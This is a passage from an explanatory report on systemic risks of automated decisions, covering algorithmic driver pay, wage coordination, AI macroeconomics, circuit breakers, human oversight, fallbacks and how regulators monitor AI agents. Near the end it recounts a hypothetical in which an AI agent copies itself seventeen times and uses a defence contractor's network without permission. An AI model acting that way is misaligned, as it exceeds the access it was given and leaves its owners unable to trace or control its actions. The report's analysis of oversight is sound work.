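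Dynamic pricing more clearly changed how Uber and its drivers split the fare. Uber's average share stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber's share was larger on expensive trips, and drivers earned less per minute on them. The amount Uber kept per hour that drivers spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70, although the earlier period included the pandemic.

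Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour after it and 21 earned more. Those who earned more tended to accept a slightly larger share of the jobs they were offered. This doesn't fit the simple theory that the system offers lower pay to drivers who accept any job, but these drivers may have accepted more jobs because their offers were better.

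Binns and colleagues' claim that dynamic pricing made pay less predictable is weaker. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's. A model trained on 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 did worse on 2023 than guessing the average. However, a model trained on 2019 explained 83% of the variation in 2024, so the old patterns had not disappeared. The meaning of one field in Uber's records also seems to have changed between early 2022 and early 2023, which could have made the models' predictions less accurate if they used it.

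Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). When the press had earlier reported that Uber kept as much as 47% of some fares, the company said such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The study supports the claim of stability, since it found that Uber's average share remained 25%, but an average can stay the same while most drivers receive a smaller share. The sample is a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to join. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers.

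### How several employers' systems could hold pay down

A worker who dislikes one employer's offer can usually look for another, which limits how far a single pay-setting system can push wages down. That protection weakens if several employers' systems lower pay together, which could happen without any agreement between the employers.

Shared data is one way that automated pay-setting can lower wages. Suppose that ten employers subscribe to the same survey of local pay, and each sets its software to pay 2% less than last quarter's average. Each employer seems to pay only slightly below the average, but the average falls by 2% every quarter and is 15% lower after two years. Workers gain nothing by moving between the ten employers, so the fall continues until people leave the area or the occupation, or an employer that is short of staff overrides the rule and pays more.

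A shared vendor could have a similar effect by passing information about individual workers between firms. The Federation of American Scientists warns that outside companies can collect data about workers and return it to workplace software as scores for "risk" or "reliability", which may affect shifts and pay. If such a score reflected driver A's willingness to work for £10, the next platform could also start with a low offer.

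Systems can also learn not to compete. Suppose two employers each pay 100 staff £15 an hour, and each worker brings in £20 an hour, so each firm earns £500 an hour. If one firm raises pay to £16 and attracts 40 of the other's workers, it earns 140 × £4 = £560. But if the other firm's software matches the rise within minutes, nobody moves, and the first firm earns 100 × £4 = £400. After a few such trials, a program that learns from experience will stop offering rises.

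These examples show only that coordination is possible. The experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high and the evidence from German petrol stations both involved sellers rather than employers. Binns and colleagues studied a single company, so their results cannot show whether employers' systems coordinate. A better test would compare wages in towns where many employers adopted the same vendor's software with wages in similar towns where only one did.

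### Laws on pay-setting

US states have considered several limits on these systems, but the strictest have had trouble becoming law. The Colorado General Assembly's bill *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) would have stopped companies from using surveillance data, such as a person's online behaviour, to set that person's pay. Employers could still have varied pay by seniority or job tasks if they told workers what data they used and how.

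Colorado's legislature passed the bill in May 2026, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June. The bill also covered retail prices, and Polis objected that it would "punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). A bill on wages alone would avoid that objection, but Polis also complained that this one covered any technology that incidentally influenced pay.

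California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision. The penalty is $500 per violation. The law does not restrict pay-setting itself. According to a June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an earlier version would have stopped employers from predicting workers' behaviour to make decisions about them, including on wages. That version also explicitly covered independent contractors, whom the final text does not mention.

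Two other states have considered broader rules:

- In New York, a bill to prohibit "surveillance wages" went to the state senate's labour committee in February 2026, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) records.
- In New Jersey, a committee discussed a bill in November but did not vote on it, Brodner (2026), in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, reports. It would require human oversight of automated employment decisions and an independent assessment of each system before use.

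Many states are choosing disclosure instead. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that a revised Colorado law requires employers to tell workers about AI tools that guide hiring, promotion and firing. A similar notice about pay would help driver A only a little, because A would learn that software set the £10 offer but not that B was getting £14.

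Exemptions could also weaken a ban. Most state proposals on wage-setting contain them, according to the National Law Review. One example is an exemption for individual wages based on data about the services a worker performs. A record of accepted jobs is arguably such data, so a court might have to decide whether A's low offer was legal.

### When automation reduces demand

Even a fair pay-setting system would offer lower wages if employers needed fewer people. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models this second route for a whole economy. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, while owners of capital save part of their income because they value wealth for its own sake. AI increases the share of tasks that firms can do with capital instead of labour. In the paper's numerical example, the owners' share of income rises from 40% to 43%.

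Suppose that output is 100 at first, so workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers spend their 60, and firms can sell everything only if owners spend the other 40 on consumption and new equipment. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed, the model implies that owners continue to spend 40. But they now receive 43% of output, so output settles at the level where 43% of it equals 40:

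40 / 0.43 = 93

Workers receive 53 and owners still receive 40, so the whole loss falls on workers. In the model, employment drops by about 13%, while people who keep their jobs earn about 1% more per hour. As in the layoff model, each firm ignores its effect on other firms' sales. Weak sales also discourage investment that would have made the economy more productive.

Fornaro and Wolf argue that policy may decide whether AI leads to a slump or a boom. They stress that they are not predicting a slump, or even calling it the most likely outcome. They describe their choice of numbers as highly speculative, and they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery, which could raise demand.

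### Defending full employment

Suppose the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone in work. In the example, output eventually rises to 110 as firms add capital. Workers' 57% share is then worth 62.7, more than they had at the start.

Workers would fare worse in the first years. If all the automation arrived at once, before firms had added any capital, output would be only 100.6 and workers would receive 57.3. With the same number of people in work, the real wage (what a wage can buy) would be 4.4% lower. People would be needed for fewer tasks, so firms would employ everyone only if wages fell.

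Employers rarely cut nominal wages, the amounts written in contracts, so the real wage falls mainly because prices rise. If nominal wages did not change, prices would have to rise by 4.6%. In the model, the fall in demand for labour at first affects prices more than the rise in productivity, which eventually lowers costs and prices as it normally does. When automation spreads gradually, as it does in the paper's simulation, prices also rise gradually.

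Once firms have finished investing, workers' smaller share of income may hold back consumption, and the central bank would then have to lower interest rates to keep everyone employed. In one simulation, the return on bonds starts at only about 0.5%, so the bank soon cuts rates to zero and can't lower them any further. Unemployment then returns, and investment falls.

### Who bears the burden

The table compares policies, assuming all the automation arrives at once and nominal wages stay the same. The figures follow from Fornaro and Wolf's equations and the values in their example.

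| Policy | Employment | Real wage | Prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect employment | Unchanged | −4.4% | +4.6% |
| Protect prices | −10% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Protect both, with a 4.4% employment subsidy | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A central bank that keeps prices stable moves the burden from everyone's wages to the tenth of workers who lose their jobs. If a law raised wages in step with prices, the real wage could not fall, and the central bank would still have to accept either the lost jobs or continuing inflation.

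An employment subsidy helps because it separates what a worker receives from what the firm pays. If the government pays 4.4% of the wage, labour costs the firm less, but the worker earns no less. Firms don't need to raise prices, and workers can keep spending. The subsidy gives the government a second instrument for its second goal, as Tinbergen's rule requires. A cut in taxes on labour would work similarly.

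In the example, a tax on owners pays for the subsidy, which costs about 2.7 units of output. Owners would be left with 40.6 units, slightly more than before the automation. Real governments can't easily tax owners without changing how much they save or where they invest. The model also assumes that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate.

The subsidy's effect also depends on when it is paid. During a slump, it raises investment because firms expect to sell more. At full employment, workers' extra spending leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment and therefore future productivity. A permanent subsidy could therefore protect wages now but lower them later.

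More productive automation would weaken the trade-off. With a 57% share, workers receive their original 60 once output reaches 105.3, so if AI immediately raised output by 5.3%, there would be no need for a fall in real wages or a subsidy. The worst kind of automation replaces many people but is barely more productive than they were. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call these "so-so technologies". Slower adoption would also help by giving firms time to add capital. Wider ownership of that capital would help too, because workers would then receive part of the owners' growing share.

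### Where displaced workers go

Fornaro and Wolf treat all workers alike, but automation usually affects some occupations first. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) study what happens when displaced workers move into jobs that AI does not do. Each additional worker there adds less to output than the last, so wages fall even in occupations with no automation. Firms don't take these wage losses into account when they decide whether to adopt AI.

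In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a country also imports its AI, and a supplier with market power can charge high fees. These fees keep consumer prices up and take money out of the country, so displaced workers can lose from both lower wages and expensive AI. They conclude that limiting the supplier's fees for both access and use can raise national welfare if the government also helps other sectors absorb the displaced workers, for example by spending more on healthcare and education and helping people move into those jobs. If the government capped only one fee, the supplier would raise the other.

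Driving for a platform is one of the easier jobs to enter, so automation elsewhere may also affect algorithmic pay by leading more people to become drivers. If 10% more drivers shared the same number of trips, each would have about 9% less paid work. Hourly pay, as the tribunal defines it, would fall from £19.06 to £17.33, even if the pay for each trip stayed the same. Drivers who spend longer waiting may accept lower offers, and a system that learns from their responses could then cut the pay for each trip.

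A government could require platforms to pay drivers for waiting time. Platforms would then have a reason to admit fewer drivers, which would protect the hourly pay of those who remained but leave some displaced workers without a job. If platforms raised fares, passengers would bear part of the cost instead.

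## Choosing safeguards and deciding when to stop

Some of the harms estimated so far call for laws or taxes, such as the proposed tax on automation. A single organisation or its regulator can use other safeguards, which work against different mechanisms. Delegating in stages is a sensible first step because it takes few resources and produces measurements that the later safeguards need.

### Delegating in stages

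Delegating in stages protects against feedback loops that grow stronger with each handover. The organisation delegates part of a decision, measures the effect, and delegates the next part only if the measurement is within a limit it set in advance. If managers set the limit later, they may be tempted to accept a slightly worse reading because everything has gone well so far.

In the invented electricity region, each further tenth of customers adds 0.12 to the gain of the price loop. If the utility never wants the gain to exceed 0.80, it has to stop adding customers at 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68, while there is still room for a whole stage. At that gain, a $10 price swing takes 30 minutes to fall below $1, so the utility can use a recovery time of 30 minutes as its limit.

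| Customers automated | Gain | Recovery time | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.48 | 20 minutes | Add the next tenth |
| 50% | 0.60 | 25 minutes | Add the next tenth |
| 60% | 0.72 | 40 minutes | Stop |

The utility stops at 60%, well below the 83% at which swings would no longer die out. With a five-hour limit on recovery time, it would have accepted the 4 hours 45 minutes at 80% and gone on to 90%, where swings grow. Larger stages need a stricter limit. If each stage covered 40% of customers, the utility would have to stop once the gain exceeded 0.32.

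A utility may be able to measure the gain without disturbing the market. If random changes in demand are independent of one another, one day's 288 five-minute prices are enough to estimate a gain of 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.05. Real changes are not independent, since a hot afternoon raises demand for hours. A cleaner test is to raise the price by a few dollars for five minutes and record how long the price takes to settle.

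The main drawback is delay, and some effects take much longer to appear than a price swing. A bank may need years to discover that it has stopped producing experienced loan officers, so it needs a separate limit, such as a minimum number of officers who decided loan applications unaided in the past month.

Staging can also fail when several organisations use up the same margin. If two device makers both observe a gain of 0.60, and each signs up another tenth of customers in the same week, the gain reaches 0.84 even though both followed the rule. Someone has to schedule their expansions so that they take turns. A trial in calm conditions can also mislead. For example, the fund that sold futures in May 2010 might have found no sign of danger in its routine sales.

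An organisation can learn more from each stage by choosing at random who goes first. If the change may affect customers through a shared price, the organisation should randomise whole towns or regions instead of individual customers.

### Speed limits and automatic pauses

A speed limit would stabilize the home devices, but it would only delay the problem with Systems A and B. An automatic pause is a stronger measure that stops activity long enough for people to find out what is happening.

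US stock exchanges have had rules for market-wide trading halts since the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onward. On 6 May 2010, the rules required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The index fell by about 9%, so the crash did not trigger a halt.

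Exchanges and regulators then added price bands for individual shares, which prevent trades at extreme prices like those of May 2010. For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

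The evidence on halts is mixed. The five-second pause in E-mini futures in 2010 came just before prices began to recover. In March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered a trading halt on four days. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0% on the first three days and 5.2% on the fourth, so prices can keep falling after a halt. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but it had no comparable days without halts.

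Price bands can also disrupt the link between a fund's price and the prices of the shares it holds, which normally steadies the market. On 24 August 2015 they caused almost 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. While some of the shares in a basket were paused, traders could not tell what the fund was worth, and many were reluctant to buy it when it looked cheap.

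Critics object that a trading halt can provoke the rush to sell that it is meant to prevent. A trader who expects the market to halt at −7% has a reason to sell at −6%, and such sales bring the halt closer. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues derive this effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), using a model of investors who disagree about the future. In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and the market is more likely to reach it than it would be without the rule.

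China seems to have experienced something similar. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and a closure for the day at 7%. Shares crossed both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the system. On 16 March 2020, US shares closed one percentage point short of the second threshold, although a strong rush to sell should have carried them past it. The wider gap between the US thresholds, six points compared with China's two, may explain much of the difference. That is a reason to leave plenty of room between thresholds rather than to give up halts.

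The Bank of England, the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are now studying whether AI trading agents herd and whether circuit breakers or kill switches would help, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞. An organisation that wants to copy the idea elsewhere should first check how its pause would affect the systems connected to it. The Virginia data centres' switch to backup power was also an automatic pause, and it disturbed the whole grid.

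### Varied designs and coordinated settings

Varied designs protect against shared errors, and coordinated settings prevent unexpected interactions between systems, but the two aims can conflict. If all data centres use the same carefully chosen limit for disconnecting from the grid, planners know what to expect, but any mistake in that limit affects every site. Letting each site choose its own limit makes them less likely to disconnect together, but then nobody can predict what the group will do.

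Using a variety of designs also requires more testing. If twenty sites share one design, the only interaction to test is that design with itself, but if they use five designs, there are 15 combinations to test, including each design with itself. A firm that insists on a different supplier may have to accept a less accurate product and may gain little diversity, since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

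A reasonable compromise is to set a common minimum and vary the requirements beyond it. A regulator could require every data centre to stay connected through five voltage dips, then assign different sites to disconnect after the sixth, eighth or tenth. US ride-through standards could provide the common minimum.

Useful variety sometimes has to be organised. In the invented electricity region at 90% automation, price swings keep growing, but the market would become stable with the same number of customers if half of the devices responded to the price before the latest one. A $10 surge would then be followed by prices $5.40 below normal, $2.48 below and $4.26 above, and the swing would stay under $1 from the 35th minute. But customers in the slower group would save less money, so few would join it by choice. The utility would have to assign the groups or let customers take turns.

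### What human reviewers can and cannot correct

Many laws rely on human oversight to catch a system's errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green adds that requiring oversight can shift the blame to front-line staff and give agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems.

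*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In another, the AI detected fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they reached only 69%. People seem to add most when they are good enough at the task to know when to trust the AI.

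Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose that software decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, or 120, but also reverse 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 294. The review leaves 374 wrong decisions instead of 200. These reviewers would reduce the total only if they reversed fewer than 1.2% of the correct decisions (120/9,800). Now suppose they see only the 1,000 files with the software's lowest confidence scores, and that these contain 150 of the errors. At the same rates, they correct 90 errors and add about 26, which leaves about 136 in total.

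Reviewers also need information that the system lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in a US child-protection service whose software had shown some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. Explanations from the software are a poor substitute for such information. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

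Tschiatschek and colleagues point to a different problem, that reviewers can undo a policy's goals even when they may change only a few decisions. For example, an employment service might have 100 training places for 1,000 applicants and want half the places to go to people over 50. If its reviewers may change 5% of the 1,000 decisions, those 50 changes are enough to move 25 places from older applicants to younger ones, which halves the older group's share. The reviewers might have a good reason for every change. If several of them work in different districts without coordinating, their separate corrections can also work against the goal.

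To guard against interaction failures, somebody has to watch the totals rather than individual cases, and have the power to stop the system. An officer who rereads a refused mortgage sees a prudent decision, because the harm lies in the number of similar refusals across the town. Speed also limits case-by-case review. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that relying on a person to oversee every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

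### A fallback that works on the day

Stopping a system is safe only if something else can take over. A fallback therefore protects against cascades and makes the other safeguards credible, because a manager with no alternative will hesitate to enforce a limit.

The expense of a fallback is easier to justify if it is also useful in normal times. A bank with 5,000 mortgage applications a year could have officers decide 500 of them before seeing the software's answer, with a senior colleague settling any disagreements. At $6 a file, the officers' share of the work would cost $3,000 a year. This would keep the officers in practice and let the bank estimate the software's error rate well enough to distinguish 2% from 4%.

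Rehearsals should test judgement as well as routine. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with some of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more difficulty keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. A bank that only checks whether its officers can still fill in the forms might therefore miss a decline in their judgement, which matters more.

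Many organisations may also rely on the same fallback. Suppose four banks each have a contract with an agency for the same 20 temporary loan officers. If all four banks' programs fail together, which is more likely if they share a supplier, each bank gets five people. Rehearsal planners should therefore ask what happens if every organisation switches to its fallback at once, as in Virginia, and how they will all switch back.

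### Who can see the whole

Each of these safeguards can fail because the organisation using it sees only its own part of the system. The European Union's AI Act does not solve this problem. It requires some companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk", but it defines the term as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model.

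The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, partly based on how many businesses use them. This second rule covers one important source of shared errors, which is thousands of firms building on the same model.

The definition leaves out risks that come from how systems are combined rather than from any one model. If four banks in a town used four different models, each trained with a thousandth of the threshold, the presumption would apply to none of them, however strongly their lending decisions reinforced one another. Voltage settings like those in Virginia involve no AI model. Delegating another decision can also raise the risk without any change to a model, and the provider must do the assessment without being able to observe how its customers'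 systems interact. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, mainly cover one system at a time. Darius and colleagues argue instead that researchers must assess systemic effects at the level of the whole, because the whole can behave badly even when each component behaves well.

The Netherlands has given that task to an algorithm watchdog within its data protection authority. The government set it up after a scandal in which officials using algorithms harmed families who received childcare benefits, and one of its jobs is to analyse systemic risks. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe mapped the organisations involved in Dutch social security, which exchange data automatically through a shared network, in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*. They found that the watchdog had no formal power at the time of their study and had to rely on informal relations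 and other supervisors' powers. They also found that the benefit agencies were under pressure both to automate for efficiency and to treat each citizen with care. An agency under both pressures may be unable to slow down even if it welcomes a warning.

### What financial authorities measured in 2025 and 2026

Financial supervisors have more power and better data than most regulators, so their progress is a fair guide to what is possible. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national authorities, received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. According to its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), most respondents collected data on how widely firms use AI, but few collected any on whether AI makes markets move together.

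The Board says no direct measure of interactions between AI models is available yet, and suggests substitutes. An authority could count how many firms use each popular model, or find out how much autonomy trading systems have. Researchers have also used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment and found that they were associated with changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices. If one company's outage changes a whole market, many traders probably depend on that company. Even so, the Board found little evidence that AI-driven correlations had affected market outcomes.

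The Board describes the International Monetary Fund's October 2024 stability report, which also used indirect evidence. The Fund analysed patent applications for AI in algorithmic trading and held private discussions with market participants, academics and AI suppliers. Patents show what firms might do, but they do not show which systems react to one another.

Fewer than half of the authorities in the Board's survey collected data every year, and none did so more often. Breeden (2026) notes in *Agents of change* that in 2024 the length of software tasks that the latest AI models could complete was doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would increase eightfold between one annual data collection and the next.

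In Britain, firms' use of AI agents seems to have moved faster than the safeguards. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading, mainly because firms thought the risks exceeded the gains. But the committee warned that firms deciding whether to adopt AI agents might ignore costs to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that by October, 46% of firms surveyed by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so they do not show how many decisions the agents make. In November the committee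 still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but said they could speed up withdrawals of deposits even if each agent worked as intended.

Authorities have begun to test how such agents interact. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), AI agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare them with simple rule-based programs, look for the causes of correlated behaviour and test whether it makes a crisis worse. The project was still under way in June. Breeden suggests that the researchers could also explore whether giving the agents different objectives would reduce the problem.

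Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of waiting too long and recommended stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the accusation and described work on AI scenarios, but did not commit the Bank to a dedicated test. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that in October AI turmoil was one of the options for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but nothing had been decided. Such an exercise would suit the problem well because it examines what every firm would do in a shock and how those actions would combine, whereas an ordinary stress test assesses whether each bank would survive.

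### A decision table for one delegation

Suppose that four banks of equal size lend in the town where banks' software lends less when house prices fall. For each 1% fall in prices, a bank cuts its lending by 4% if officers decide and by 6% if software decides, because the software never makes an exception. Each 1% fall in the town's lending lowers house prices by another 0.15%.

With officers at all four banks, the gain is 4 × 0.15 = 0.60. Because the gain is below 1, the fall eventually stops. The total fall is the first fall divided by (1 − gain), which here is 2.5 times the first fall.

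| Banks that use software | Gain | Total fall after prices first drop by 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.675 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.825 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 10.0% |

Two banks already use software, and the third now proposes to let software decide its 5,000 applications a year. The supervisor will accept a total fall of at most 5%, which corresponds to a gain of 0.80. The third bank's officers get 4% of decisions wrong. The limits and results below are invented, and a real bank would have to justify its own.

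| Measurement | Proceed if | Stop if | Result | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can one set of lending rules meet the bank's targets for both growth and defaults? | Yes | No | Yes | Proceed |
| Wrong decisions in a blind sample of 500 files | Below 3% | Above 4% | 2% | Proceed |
| Gain of the house-price loop with this bank included | 0.80 or less | 1 or more | 0.825 | Change: limit the cut in lending to 5.3% for each 1% fall in prices |
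| Good applicants wrongly refused whom both other programs would also refuse | Below 25% | Above 75% | 60% | Change: an officer decides cases close to the cut-off |
| Correct decisions that reviewers reverse | Below 1.2% | Reviewers add errors even in uncertain cases | 3% | Change: review only the uncertain cases |
| Urgent applications that officers can decide without the software | All, with a rehearsal in the past six months | Fewer than half | All, but the last rehearsal was nine months ago | Change: rehearse before the first stage |

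One result in the "stop" column is enough to stop the project, because a low error rate can't compensate for a loop that keeps growing. Here the bank can go ahead once it has made four changes. It would start with a tenth of its applications and repeat the measurements at each stage.

The third bank cannot fill in the row on house prices without data from its competitors, so the supervisor would have to supply the figure. The supervisor also has to decide what is fair to each bank. If the third bank's software cuts lending by 5.3%, the gain is already at its limit, and the fourth bank could not adopt software that responds more strongly than its officers do. The alternative is to limit the cut to 5.3% at all four banks, including the two that adopted software before anyone was tracking the gain.

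### The cost of saying no

Refusing the third bank's software also has consequences, because the software would cut the error rate from 4% to 2% and prevent 100 wrong decisions a year. At an average of $2,000 each, those errors cost the bank $200,000 a year, and some applicants lose a home they could have afforded.

Suppose the town's houses are worth $2 billion and that prices drop by 1% once every five years. Without the changes in the table, the third bank's software would deepen the total fall from 4.0% to 5.7%, or by about $34 million. Refusing the software would avoid that but cost $1 million in lending errors over the five years. Most of the $34 million is not a loss to society, because buyers gain what sellers lose, so refusal is worthwhile only if real damage, such as bankruptcies, exceeds about 3% of the $34 million. With the limit on lending cuts, the extra fall is $20 million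 and the threshold rises to 5%.

An automated system should be compared with how people decide now, including their mistakes. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that organisations without a predictive model still have some way of deciding, often crude priority rules or the judgement of whoever is on duty. They describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A university that refused such a programme out of caution would have harmed students without anyone noticing.

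Other tools have brought much less benefit. Liu and colleagues also report that a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases in an outside evaluation while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. In one trial, employment caseworkers largely ignored the software's recommendations. Claims about the benefit of delegating a decision therefore need as much evidence as claims about the risk.

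Automated systems may reduce one systemic risk, herding. In a preliminary paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of human investors, and the models followed the crowd less than people had. This is a point in favour of delegation, although agents that never copy one another can still act alike if they share a design.

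When there is too little evidence to decide, a small trial that the organisation can reverse is usually better than a permanent refusal. The third bank could start with its own records. If they cover the last fall in house prices, it can run the software on the applications from that period and compare how many loans the software would have refused with how many its officers refused.

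## Establishing what went wrong when no system was faulty

A bank that passes every test in its decision table can still take part in a failure, because the tests rely on estimates. Investigators then need to know whether the cause was a faulty system, a misaligned system, or an interaction failure. Repairing a program won't help if it already did what its owner wanted, but it is equally wrong to blame a "systemic failure" when somebody wrote a bad rule.

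### The replacement test

An investigation can proceed in four steps:

1. Reconstruct the timeline, recording what each system observed and did, and when.
2. Check each system against its specification.
3. Check each system against its owner's wishes.
4. Ask whether replacing any one system with a perfect one would have prevented the failure.

A "perfect" system here follows its specification without error and does what its owner wants, but has no more information about other systems than the real one could have had. Without that limit, the test would blame a single system for almost any accident, because a program that knew in advance what the others would do could almost always prevent it. If replacing one system with a perfect one would have prevented the accident, that system was faulty or misaligned. If prevention would have required changing several systems or the links between them,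 the accident was an interaction failure.

Suppose that all four banks in the imaginary town use software when house prices first drop by 1%. The total fall is 10%, twice what the supervisor accepts. This is an interaction failure. Each program follows the rules its bank wanted, so a perfect replacement would make the same decisions. Even if one bank had gone back to its officers, prices would have fallen by 5.7%. To keep the fall within 5% on its own, a bank would have had to cut lending by no more than 3.3% for each 1% fall in prices. Even its officers would have cut lending by more than that, and the bank would have taken on extra risk mainly for the benefit of others.

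The test can mislead when several things go wrong independently. If two pipes burst and either alone could have flooded the cellar, the cellar would still have flooded if only one had been sound, even though the pipes did not affect each other. Investigators should therefore repeat the test assuming that every system had worked perfectly. If the harm would still have happened, repairs alone could not have prevented it, and somebody has to change the rules or the links between the systems. Otherwise, repairing all the faults is one possible remedy.

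The timeline is often the hardest part to establish, because each company keeps only its own records and these may look normal. The data centres in Virginia, for instance, logged successful transfers to backup power. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a worse, hypothetical case. A user lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that authorised the change. To be able to investigate, an organisation must therefore record which agent did what, and for whom, before anything goes wrong.

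Specifications can be just as hard to establish. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an AI agent's specification effectively changes with each user request, so investigators need the instructions as they stood at the time. They also need to know what the owner wanted at the time. After a disaster, owners will sincerely deny having wanted it, so budgets, targets and minutes from before the event are better evidence.

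### Accidents as failures of control

The replacement test classifies a failure but doesn't explain how the conditions for it arose. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to explain how such conditions arise. She argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the most effective models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including organisational ones.

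STAMP defines safety as keeping a system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A controller, which may be a program or a person such as a manager, acts on a model of the process and updates it from feedback. Accidents happen when the controls do not enforce the constraints. This can happen because a part breaks, feedback arrives too late, or the controller's model no longer matches reality. In the town with four banks, the constraint would be a limit on the fall in house prices, and the analysis would show that no controller was responsible for enforcing it.

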